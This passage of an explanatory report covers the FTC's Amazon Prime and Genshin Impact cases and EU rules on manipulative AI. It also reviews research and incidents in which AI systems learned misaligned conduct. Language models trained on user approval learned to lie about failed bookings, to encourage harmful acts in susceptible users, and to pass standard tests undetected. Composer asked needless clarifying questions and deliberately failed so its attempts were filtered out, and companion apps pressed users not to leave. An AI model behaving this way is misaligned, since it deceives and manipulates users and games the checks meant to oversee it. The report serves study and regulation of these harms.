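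### Four years of choosing sign-ups over clarity

Amazon judged the team responsible for Prime by the number of subscribers. A separate design team, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated, repeatedly asked for clearer sign-up pages. The FTC's complaint gives this account of what happened:

| Year | What staff tried or proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A test on a small share of US customers, with a button that mentioned the free trial, a plain "No Thanks" link and a visible price | Sign-ups fell, and the Prime team ended the project |
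| 2019 | A memo to senior executives about people who joined without knowing it | An executive allowed improvements only if they did not hurt sign-ups |
| 2020 | A "No thanks" button, a visible price and a clearer sign-up button, introduced in September | Subscriptions fell, and executives decided in December to undo the changes |
| 2021 | Further proposals, followed in March by an FTC demand for information | Amazon decided around May to make changes |

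The FTC says Amazon's leaders reversed four experiments during these years. The details in its complaint match that summary only for 2018 and 2020, but they support the broader accusation that executives knew about the problem and put subscriber numbers first. The public version of the complaint omits how far sign-ups fell.

An optimizer scored on sign-ups would have made the same choices as Amazon in 2018 and 2020. It would have tried the clearer page, counted fewer new subscribers and gone back to the old page, because its score would count mistaken sign-ups as much as deliberate ones. In a 2020 memo, some employees called the company's approach "short sighted" because its experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members, and they proposed considering customers' trust as well.

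Amazon's employees argued about the decision in writing. One wrote to a vice-president that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money. At a meeting in 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. An optimizer would have made that trade-off by maximizing its score, and the company might never have discussed it.

A 2021 memo discussed how much friction to add to the sign-up process, given the subscriptions that would be lost. Here, friction meant making people stop and notice what they were agreeing to, which would have protected customers. The memo also discussed whether to simplify cancellation for some subscribers "while taking others through a longer path", which would have been friction tailored to the customer. The FTC does not allege that Amazon adopted this idea, and the passages it quotes do not specify who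 would have got the longer path.

Amazon disputed the FTC's account of what the company's staff knew. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined Prime by mistake, and executives said they worked constantly to improve the service.

### What the judge decided without a trial

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms. He decided these questions without a jury because he thought no reasonable jury could decide them differently. Customers entered their payment details on one page and saw the terms on the next, so images of the pages in order were enough to prove the violation, and he did not need to consider why Amazon had arranged them that way.

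The judge left three other questions to a jury: whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. For the last question, he adopted Amazon's definition of simple, "readily understood or performed". Amazon argued that customers could also cancel by phone, chat or email, or through a help page. The FTC replied that very few did, and the judge accepted that a jury could infer that people did not know about these methods.

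The judge also considered whether three executives were personally liable. The FTC had to show that each had taken part in the practices or had authority to control them, and that each knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or deliberately avoided learning it. It did not have to prove intent to defraud. Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani had run Prime and received repeated reports of customers' problems, so the judge held that they would be liable for any violations by Amazon during their time in charge. He left the liability of the third executive, Russell Grandinetti, to the jury because there was evidence that Grandinetti had been less involved.

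The remaining dispute about knowledge concerned civil penalties, which are payments to the government on top of refunds. To obtain them, the FTC had to prove that Amazon knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and against the rules, or that a reasonable person in its position would have known. It relied partly on internal documents, including one that called unintended sign-ups "an unspoken cancer". It also cited its 2021 notice to Amazon that it was investigating possible ROSCA violations. The judge left this question to the jury too.

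### The $2.5 billion settlement

Amazon settled on 25 September, two days after opening arguments and before the jury reached a verdict. It did not admit guilt, as Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports. Amazon said it worked "incredibly hard" to make joining or cancelling Prime clear and simple. The settlement also covered Lindsay and Ghani. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that Grandinetti left the case and that the terms last ten years.

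The total consists of a $1 billion civil penalty, the largest ever for breaking an FTC rule, and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted sign-ups or failed attempts to cancel affected 35 million people, so the refund money comes to about $43 per person, or roughly three months of Prime. The FTC calls this full relief. Amazon had estimated how many subscribers did not know they had joined, but the public version of the FTC's complaint omits the number, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company paid more than it had gained.

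The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) required automatic payments of up to $51 to people who joined Prime through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year afterwards. Others who used no more than ten benefits a year could submit a claim. The order therefore treats low use as a sign that people had not wanted the subscription. This measure is rough, since some people pay for things they mean to use but never do, but it does not rely on anyone's memory or on internal documents.

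Amazon must also provide a clear way to decline Prime, mention Prime on the button that signs people up, and display the price and automatic renewal on the same page. Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. These terms restrict the finished design, so Amazon would have to meet them even if an optimizer designed its pages.

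### The cancellation rule that a court struck down

The FTC had tried to impose a similar requirement on all sellers through its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made ending a subscription no harder than starting one. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the whole rule because the FTC had not completed an economic analysis legally required for major rules. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that this restored the original 1973 rule. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) describes that rule as covering only plans such as a product of the month, in which the seller ships goods and bills for them unless the customer declines.

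The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with a request for comments, open until 13 April. It did not propose any text and asked, among other things, whether a new rule was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). In May, Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) confirmed that the 2024 rule was not in effect and that the FTC was relying on ROSCA and its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

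Under its settlement, Amazon has to meet a more specific standard than many of its competitors. Under ROSCA alone, a company can argue in each case about whether its cancellation process is simple. If the FTC adopts a new rule on subscriptions, that rule will replace the settlement's design and cancellation terms.

### Odds and currencies in Genshin Impact

Genshin Impact is a free fantasy game in which players collect heroes and weapons, many of them from loot boxes. The FTC accused its publisher, Cognosphere, of misleading players about the odds and cost of loot box prizes, and of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Ferguson (2025), one of the five commissioners, explained which accusations he accepted in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He was the FTC's chairman by the time Amazon settled.

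During limited promotions, each loot box had a 0.3% chance of containing the featured hero and a 0.3% chance of containing a different top-rank hero. Cognosphere advertised a "massive drop-rate boost". Players who pressed a button for details saw a picture of the featured hero beside the figure 50%, which apparently meant that half of the top-rank heroes won would be the featured one. To work out the real odds, a player had to press a second button, find the base probability of 0.6%, and combine it with another statement that sometimes appeared only after scrolling down.

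Someone who took 50% as the chance per box would expect to need about two boxes. Each box had a 0.3% chance of containing the hero, so buying ten for around $25 gave about a 3% chance of getting it. Ferguson agreed that this was deceptive. His reasoning, like the judge's ruling on the order of Amazon's pages, relied on what customers saw and not on anyone's motive.

The commissioners disagreed about the game's virtual currencies. Players bought Genesis Crystals with real money, exchanged them for Primogems, and exchanged 160 Primogems for a token that opened one box. The FTC called this confusing and alleged that it hid the real cost of $2.42 to $2.67 per box. Ferguson replied that crystals and Primogems exchanged one for one, so the calculation was no harder than comparing jars of peanut butter of different sizes.

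Ferguson also rejected two claims that it was unfair to offer this currency system to children and teenagers and to market loot boxes to them. Some parents had discovered charges of thousands of dollars. He argued that even if this was a substantial injury, parents could reasonably avoid it by withholding their credit cards or using the controls on their children's phones. He noted that the FTC's own privacy rule treats the ability to pay by card as evidence that a user is an adult.

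This reasoning is strongest for a parent who knows that the game sells loot boxes. A parent who approves one small purchase may not expect the pressure to make another. Ferguson accepted that aiming something like a virtual slot machine at children could be unfair, but he wanted strong evidence on all three parts of the test. The surveys linking loot boxes to problem gambling would probably not satisfy him, because they leave the cause of the link uncertain.

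All five commissioners voted to bring the case, but Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the accusations about currencies and unfairness, as Graphic Policy's *Genshin Impact Game Developer Will Be Banned from Selling Lootboxes to Teens* (2025) reports. Cognosphere called many of the allegations inaccurate but said it had settled because it valued its players' trust.

Genshin Impact's developer agreed to pay $20 million and to block purchases by children under 16 unless a parent consents, according to ICPEN's *FTC takes action against Genshin Impact Game Developer*. It may sell loot boxes for virtual currency only if players can also buy them directly with real money. ESRB's *A Kids Privacy Adventure* adds that the company must delete data already collected from players under 13 unless their parents agree to let it keep the data. Because this case, like Amazon's, ended in a settlement,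 no court ruled on the contested points, including the claims of unfairness.

### If nobody had described the obstacle

Suppose a streaming service uses software to choose between a one-page and a four-page cancellation process for each subscriber, and the software is set to maximize revenue over the next month. Of every 1,000 people who try to cancel, 950 succeed with one page and 700 with four. At $15 a month, the longer process brings in $3,750 more, so the software learns to use it. If some subscribers give up more easily, it may learn to use the longer process mainly on them. No employee has compared the two processes or written about either.

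The FTC could still try to prove that cancelling was not simple for those who got four pages. The company would have records of the steps each person went through and whether they finished. If most of the extra 250 who gave up then stopped using the service, the FTC would have the same kind of evidence it had about Iliad. But an investigator who opened one account and cancelled it might get the short process and find nothing wrong.

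The law is harder to apply to the puzzle game. If the company advertised its boards as random while software arranged near misses for likely buyers, the FTC could call that deceptive. If the company said nothing about how it chose boards, the FTC would have to argue that its silence was misleading because players assume near misses come from luck or skill. That argument seems reasonable, but it would be easier to dispute than a case based on a false statement.

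The alternative is a claim of unfairness. The company's payment records could show how much players spent, and a sale-off comparison could help show how much of that spending was due to the added difficulty. Ferguson's view of the currencies might suggest that players could avoid the loss, since the price of extra moves is visible and nobody has to buy them. But he did not think a visible price excused misleading odds. A player who knows that five moves cost a dollar still cannot judge whether to buy them if the software has secretly arranged the failure.

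The FTC would also have to weigh the harm against the company's likely defence that selling moves keeps the game free for everyone else.

| What the FTC has to prove | Evidence in the two cases | If an optimizer chose the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading claim about something important | Genshin Impact's screens about odds | Provable if the company kept a record of what each user saw |
| Substantial injury | Large bills run up by children | Provable from payment records |
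| Injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid | Disputed in Genshin Impact | Easier to argue if users could not notice the obstacle |
| Terms disclosed too late (ROSCA) | The order of Amazon's pages | Provable, but only for subscriptions |
| No simple way to cancel (ROSCA) | The steps in Iliad and the people who gave up | Provable from records of each user's path |
| Knowledge, for civil penalties | Amazon's memos and the FTC's notice in 2021 | Difficult until someone warns the company |
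| Executives' knowledge or recklessness | Reports sent to Lindsay and Ghani | Difficult unless they saw the results |

Without the memos, the FTC would have had more trouble obtaining the $1 billion penalty than the $1.5 billion in refunds. It could partly make up for this by warning the company, which could not easily plead ignorance if it then left the software running. Executives who ignored complaints about such a system might also count as recklessly indifferent. The kind of penalty Amazon paid applies only to breaches of particular rules, and ROSCA counts as one. A game that sold only single purchases could break the general ban on unfair practices without breaking such a rule. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI can apply to a system's effects even if nobody intended them.

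### Demanding answers before there is a suspect

The FTC can find out how a system works without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it used this power to question eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and McKinsey, about products that use personal data to set individual prices. In early findings published in January 2025, FTC staff reported that such tools could use a person's location, browsing history and even mouse movements.

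In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer AI chatbots as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information. It asked, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm. The FTC did not accuse the companies of anything in these orders.

The FTC's pricing orders covered what people pay, but it could use the same power to ask about how long they wait and how often they fail. A request for documents about making a product worse would probably miss a strategy the optimizer had learned. The FTC would need to ask what the optimizer's objective was, which delays or difficulty settings it could change, which users received each version it tried, and how sales and cancellations differed between versions.

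Even then, the FTC would depend on companies to answer fully. In the Amazon case, the FTC produced evidence that Amazon knew of employees likely to hold relevant documents and search terms likely to find them, but did not initially tell investigators about them.

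## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and two of the bans could apply to a system that has learned to create obstacles. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

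*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explains both bans in detail. The guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a court could read the law differently. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, but not software that only follows rules people wrote. It would probably not apply to odds that a games company's staff set by hand, as Nexon's did in MapleStory.

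### The ban on manipulation and a tutoring app

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
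- This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from there to the harm.

A hypothetical maths app has 200,000 students, some of them under 18. The exercises are free, but about ten times a week the app offers each student a hint for 50 cents. A model chooses the exercises. The company trains it to increase revenue, and it learns to set a much harder exercise just before each offer. This raises the share of students who buy the hint from 4% to 7%. Nobody at the company asked for this or noticed it, and the company advertises the exercises as "matched to your level".

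The company clearly uses an AI system. It could not avoid the ban by calling the practice an experiment, because the Act's exemption for research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Techniques that nobody asked for

The European Commission interprets the ban as also covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", even though the word "purposefully" seems to require that somebody had a purpose. A system might learn manipulation from training data that contain many examples of it, or by gaming the human feedback used to train it. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation for the first possibility and Amodei and colleagues' paper on reward hacking for the second. It adds that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on its task, which is close to what happens in the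 tutoring app.

The ban exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The company might argue that the hard exercises are incidental to good teaching, since students learn by struggling. A sale-off comparison, with hints free, would show whether the hard exercises still clustered before the offers. A company that had never looked for such a pattern would also have difficulty showing that it had taken precautions.

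The technique fits the Commission's description of manipulative techniques better than it fits the ordinary meaning of "subliminal". Students see the exercise in full, and the Commission's description covers techniques that exploit situational factors, such as the frustration of being stuck. The advertising could also make the technique deceptive. This part of the claim would probably succeed.

### Whether the student's decision was distorted

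The company's lack of intent does not help it here either. According to the European Commission, the system itself can have the objective of distorting behaviour, and having that effect is enough even without the objective. The effect need not have happened yet if there are good grounds to think it likely. In the tutoring app, the purchase figures are direct evidence of the effect, since three of every seven hints that students buy after a hard exercise are ones they would not have bought after an ordinary one.

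The company can reasonably reply that harder exercises create a real need for hints. A student who is stuck, sees a price of 50 cents and gets a hint that works may seem to have made an informed decision. But for the Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour. A student who thinks the exercise matches their level may buy the hint to avoid falling behind. If they knew that the app had picked an unusually hard exercise because a sale was coming, they might skip it. So the claim is arguable, though a court could decide that this falls short of an appreciable impairment.

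Authorities normally consider how a practice affects an average member of the group it targets. The guidelines also let them consider its effect on specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. This would matter if the model set the hardest exercises only for students who tended to pay.

### Many small purchases

The claim probably fails the requirement of significant harm. The hard exercises raise the average student's purchases by 0.3 hints a week, which is 15 cents a week or €6 over a 40-week school year. The company earns an extra €1.2 million from all its students.

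The Act does not define significant harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Short-lived and reversible effects may still count if they occur often, so an authority could add up one student's purchases over the year. It could not rely only on the total for all students, because the Commission also says the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". A loss of €6 per person is unlikely to qualify, no matter how many people suffer it.

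Some students lose more. A student who buys a hint after every hard exercise, and would otherwise have bought none, spends €200 a year. That might be significant harm for a poor family, but this is far from certain. The threshold of significant harm would be much easier to reach in a game with expensive random items. The MapleStory player who won a partial refund had spent 11 million won (over $8,000), and a learned system that caused even a fraction of such spending could do significant financial harm.

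The students' lawyers might do better to argue non-financial harm. Students who keep failing might decide that they are bad at maths and give it up. The Commission accepts that psychological harm counts and that different harms can combine. But the claim would need evidence, for example that more students dropped the subject when they got the hard exercises. It also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

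### Children and people in financial difficulty

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to apply in one respect, because it does not require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The harm must still be significant, but the European Commission recommends caution with children, since a harm that is minor for an adult may be unacceptable for a child. One of its examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. The harms in that example, which include addiction, lost sleep and poor school results, are much more serious than €6.

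Article 5(1)(b) covers an app with child users only if the system exploits a vulnerability that they have because of their age. If the system sets hard exercises for everyone, Article 5(1)(a) is the relevant ban. If it has learned that 13-year-olds are especially likely to pay after failing, and makes their exercises harder than other people's, Article 5(1)(b) fits better.

The ban also protects people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. The guidelines are more lenient here towards systems that nobody designed to do harm. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. This changes if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to do significant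 harm, yet does nothing. A regulator's warning could therefore matter in Europe, as it could when the US Federal Trade Commission seeks penalties.

### Laws without the harm threshold

Critics think European law requires too much proof of harm. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that companies can spend years disputing whether harm was "significant" or manipulation "material", while vulnerable users go on suffering. But the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and lead to the Act's highest fines. Practices that fall below the threshold may still break other laws.

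| Rule | Whom it covers | Must the harm be significant? | Hard exercises before a paid hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that supply or use AI | Yes | Probably fails on harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business selling to consumers | No | Probably the strongest claim |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | No | Probably does not apply |
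| Principles on in-game currencies (2025) | Games companies, as guidance | No | Relevant only if a game sells hints for virtual currency |

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. Buying a 50-cent hint is such a decision. An authority could argue that the promise of exercises "matched to your level" was misleading, and it would not have to show that anyone lost much money.

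Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. The tutoring app is probably not a platform, and the directive covers selling hints anyway. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that European laws describe dark patterns with different words, including "coerce", "deceive" and "materially distort", which has caused confusion.

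In March 2025 the EU's network of national consumer authorities published principles on in-game currencies, based on existing consumer law. Under these principles, games should, for example, show prices in real money and not force players to buy more currency than they need. Designers should also take account of vulnerable players, but the principles mainly concern how games sell currency, not how hard the games are.

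A second criticism is that distortion is too hard to prove. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but the practices have spread because regulators must make a complex legal assessment of each one. One reply is that a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer, not what share of people it misled. An optimizer also compares different versions as it learns, so the company may hold the evidence a regulator needs, such as the 4% and 7% in the example, though the regulator must first know to ask for it.

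### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. For the largest cross-border cases, the Commission wants the power to investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

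The proposal would close the gap in the Digital Services Act by prohibiting all businesses from using manipulative online interfaces. It also lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse an offer. Regulators would no longer have to prove distortion for these ten patterns.

A leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act would bar companies from offering minors paid loot boxes or "pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026). The second ban includes paid ways past artificial difficulty walls, according to Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026). If a puzzle game could not sell extra moves to children, an optimizer could not profit from those sales by making their boards harder, and nobody would have to investigate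 why a board was hard. Albert, Sax and Helberger's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) traces manipulative design to companies' business incentives, and this ban would remove one of them. It is less clear whether a paid hint in a tutoring app would count as paying to progress.

Adults would get weaker protection. Games could still sell them loot boxes, but would have to publish the odds and let players turn the boxes off. Companies would also have to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay and engagement streaks. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls so tedious that people blame the law. An off switch would be even less useful against learned friction,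 since students cannot turn off an adjustment they do not know about.

The rules on personalization would not help them either. These rules would restrict personalized advertising and prohibit personalized prices likely to harm a consumer the seller knows is a minor or vulnerable, but the tutoring app charges everyone 50 cents and personalizes only the difficulty.

Experts disagree about how much the proposal would protect people who are vulnerable only at certain moments. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, not just age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes wording that requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A student who is tired and worried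 about tomorrow's exam might not meet that standard, even though a hint may be easiest to sell at that moment.

Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports that two European games industry trade bodies used those words to describe the proposal's restrictions. They argue that it would treat every game with an age rating below 18 as aimed at children. Petrov points out that, on this reading, a game rated 16 would count as aimed at minors and could not sell random items, although PEGI, Europe's age-rating system, has rated games that sell them 16 or higher since June 2026. A publisher that wanted to keep selling them would need an 18 rating. The consumer organization BEUC supports the proposal, saying it would give people back control over their time and money.

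## Language models trained on user feedback that learned to manipulate

The European Commission warns that an AI system may learn to manipulate people by gaming the feedback used to train it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already observed this in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to encourage gambling, drug use and theft. When only a few users approved of such encouragement, a model learned to give it only to them.

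These models had nothing to sell, and nobody has publicly shown that a deployed AI product has learned to create an obstacle and sell its removal. But several parts of the strategy have appeared separately, some in products with real users.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose safety training made it behave acceptably in most of their tests. They set up four kinds of conversation, with about 130,000 different openings.

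| Setting | Situation | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about the error | To report a successful booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
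| Politics | A user asks a leading question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model answered a batch of simulated users, and a second language model, playing those users, rated the answers from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only good and bad examples, to make answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second less likely. The updated model then answered the next batch.

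Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether to sell medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, also became more harmful with the same training.

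The model learned to lie about bookings without being asked to. The simulated users could not see the booking tool, so they tended to rate a false report of success above an honest report of an error.

The experiment is evidence that models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate, but it doesn't establish how often they would. In most settings the ratings came from another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the trained model may partly have learned what Llama rates highly. The booking tool always failed, and the advice setting assumed that harmful choices turned out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic.

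### Singling out the users who could be influenced

Many real people would disapprove of a therapist encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues split the users in the therapy setting into a susceptible group, who approved of such encouragement, and a larger group who did not. Notes about each user described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

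An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with a susceptible user and lowers it by 4 with anyone else. If the model has to treat everyone alike, encouragement raises the average rating only when more than four sevenths of users (about 57%) are susceptible. If it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the susceptible users. When they make up 2% of users, this raises the average rating by only 0.06 points, but no lower ratings from other users offset the gain. The same reasoning applies to sales in mobile games, where few players pay.

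The model did not need to be told who was gullible. In further tests, half the users were susceptible and Williams and colleagues changed the clues:

- When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, the model learned to target the users who liked red. It did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because that word made the original model more careful.
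- When there were no notes and the opening messages gave little away, the model had difficulty after one message but none after two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model could rely only on what users wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

A product could therefore target people without a stored profile, as long as something in the conversation correlates with how they will respond.

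### Why standard tests found little

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test adds a user's guess to a quiz question and checks whether the model's answer changes. Scores often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Quiz questions contain none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

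Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model discard harmful conversations before each update. In the booking setting, this stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This is a kind of learned friction, because the user wanted a ticket and the model got in the way. The model earned better ratings by avoiding the failed booking, and it did not offer to remove the obstacle in exchange for anything.

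A later benchmark, *DarkBench*, tests for manipulation more directly. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour and gave them to 14 models from 2024 or earlier. Three of the 14 also judged the replies, including their own. These judges found the behaviours in 48% of conversations on average, with model averages from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

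The most common behaviour was "sneaking" (79%), which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarize or rephrase it. "User retention" (77%) covers attempts to build a false sense of friendship. The prompts were meant to provoke these behaviours, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. The paper also says that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but the models' replies alone are not enough to establish this.

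None of DarkBench's six categories covers making a service worse or selling an improvement. DarkBench also uses one prompt and one reply, but creating an obstacle and then selling its removal takes at least two steps. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a newer test called ImpactBench simulates longer conversations and measures effects on people. The same paper cites research in which users who recognized a manipulative design said it influenced them anyway, so a warning label may not protect them much.

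### Three systems trained on real users' reactions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). According to the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

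The incident provides evidence from outside the laboratory for two of Williams and colleagues' findings. Training on approval made a model worse for its users, and the tests before release missed the problem. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good ratings in live comparisons persuaded OpenAI to release it. However, there is no sign that the updated model singled out susceptible people, and it flattered users rather than creating obstacles for them.

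Meta also trained a model on live reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can add to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets one. They trained a model to predict which answers would receive hearts, then rewarded a chatbot for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a test on real users, giving predicted hearts a small weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat.

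When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot repeatedly ended its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they finish a pleasant conversation, so an answer that sounds like a goodbye attracts more of them. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. A new user whose share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Returning users are worth money to a company, but the reward did not include sales.

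The nearest deployed case involves Composer, a model that writes and edits code in the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes retraining it on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

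Composer learned to impose friction on real customers, without anyone intending it, by asking unnecessary questions that they had to answer before getting any code. It was rewarded for avoiding bad edits, though, and Jackson and colleagues describe no sale that followed. In their other example, they had been discarding from the data any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task.

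### Companions that resist a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

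Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of replies, for example by suggesting that it was too early to go or that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did so, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, which fits a commercial explanation, but a single app is weak evidence.

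De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
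|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
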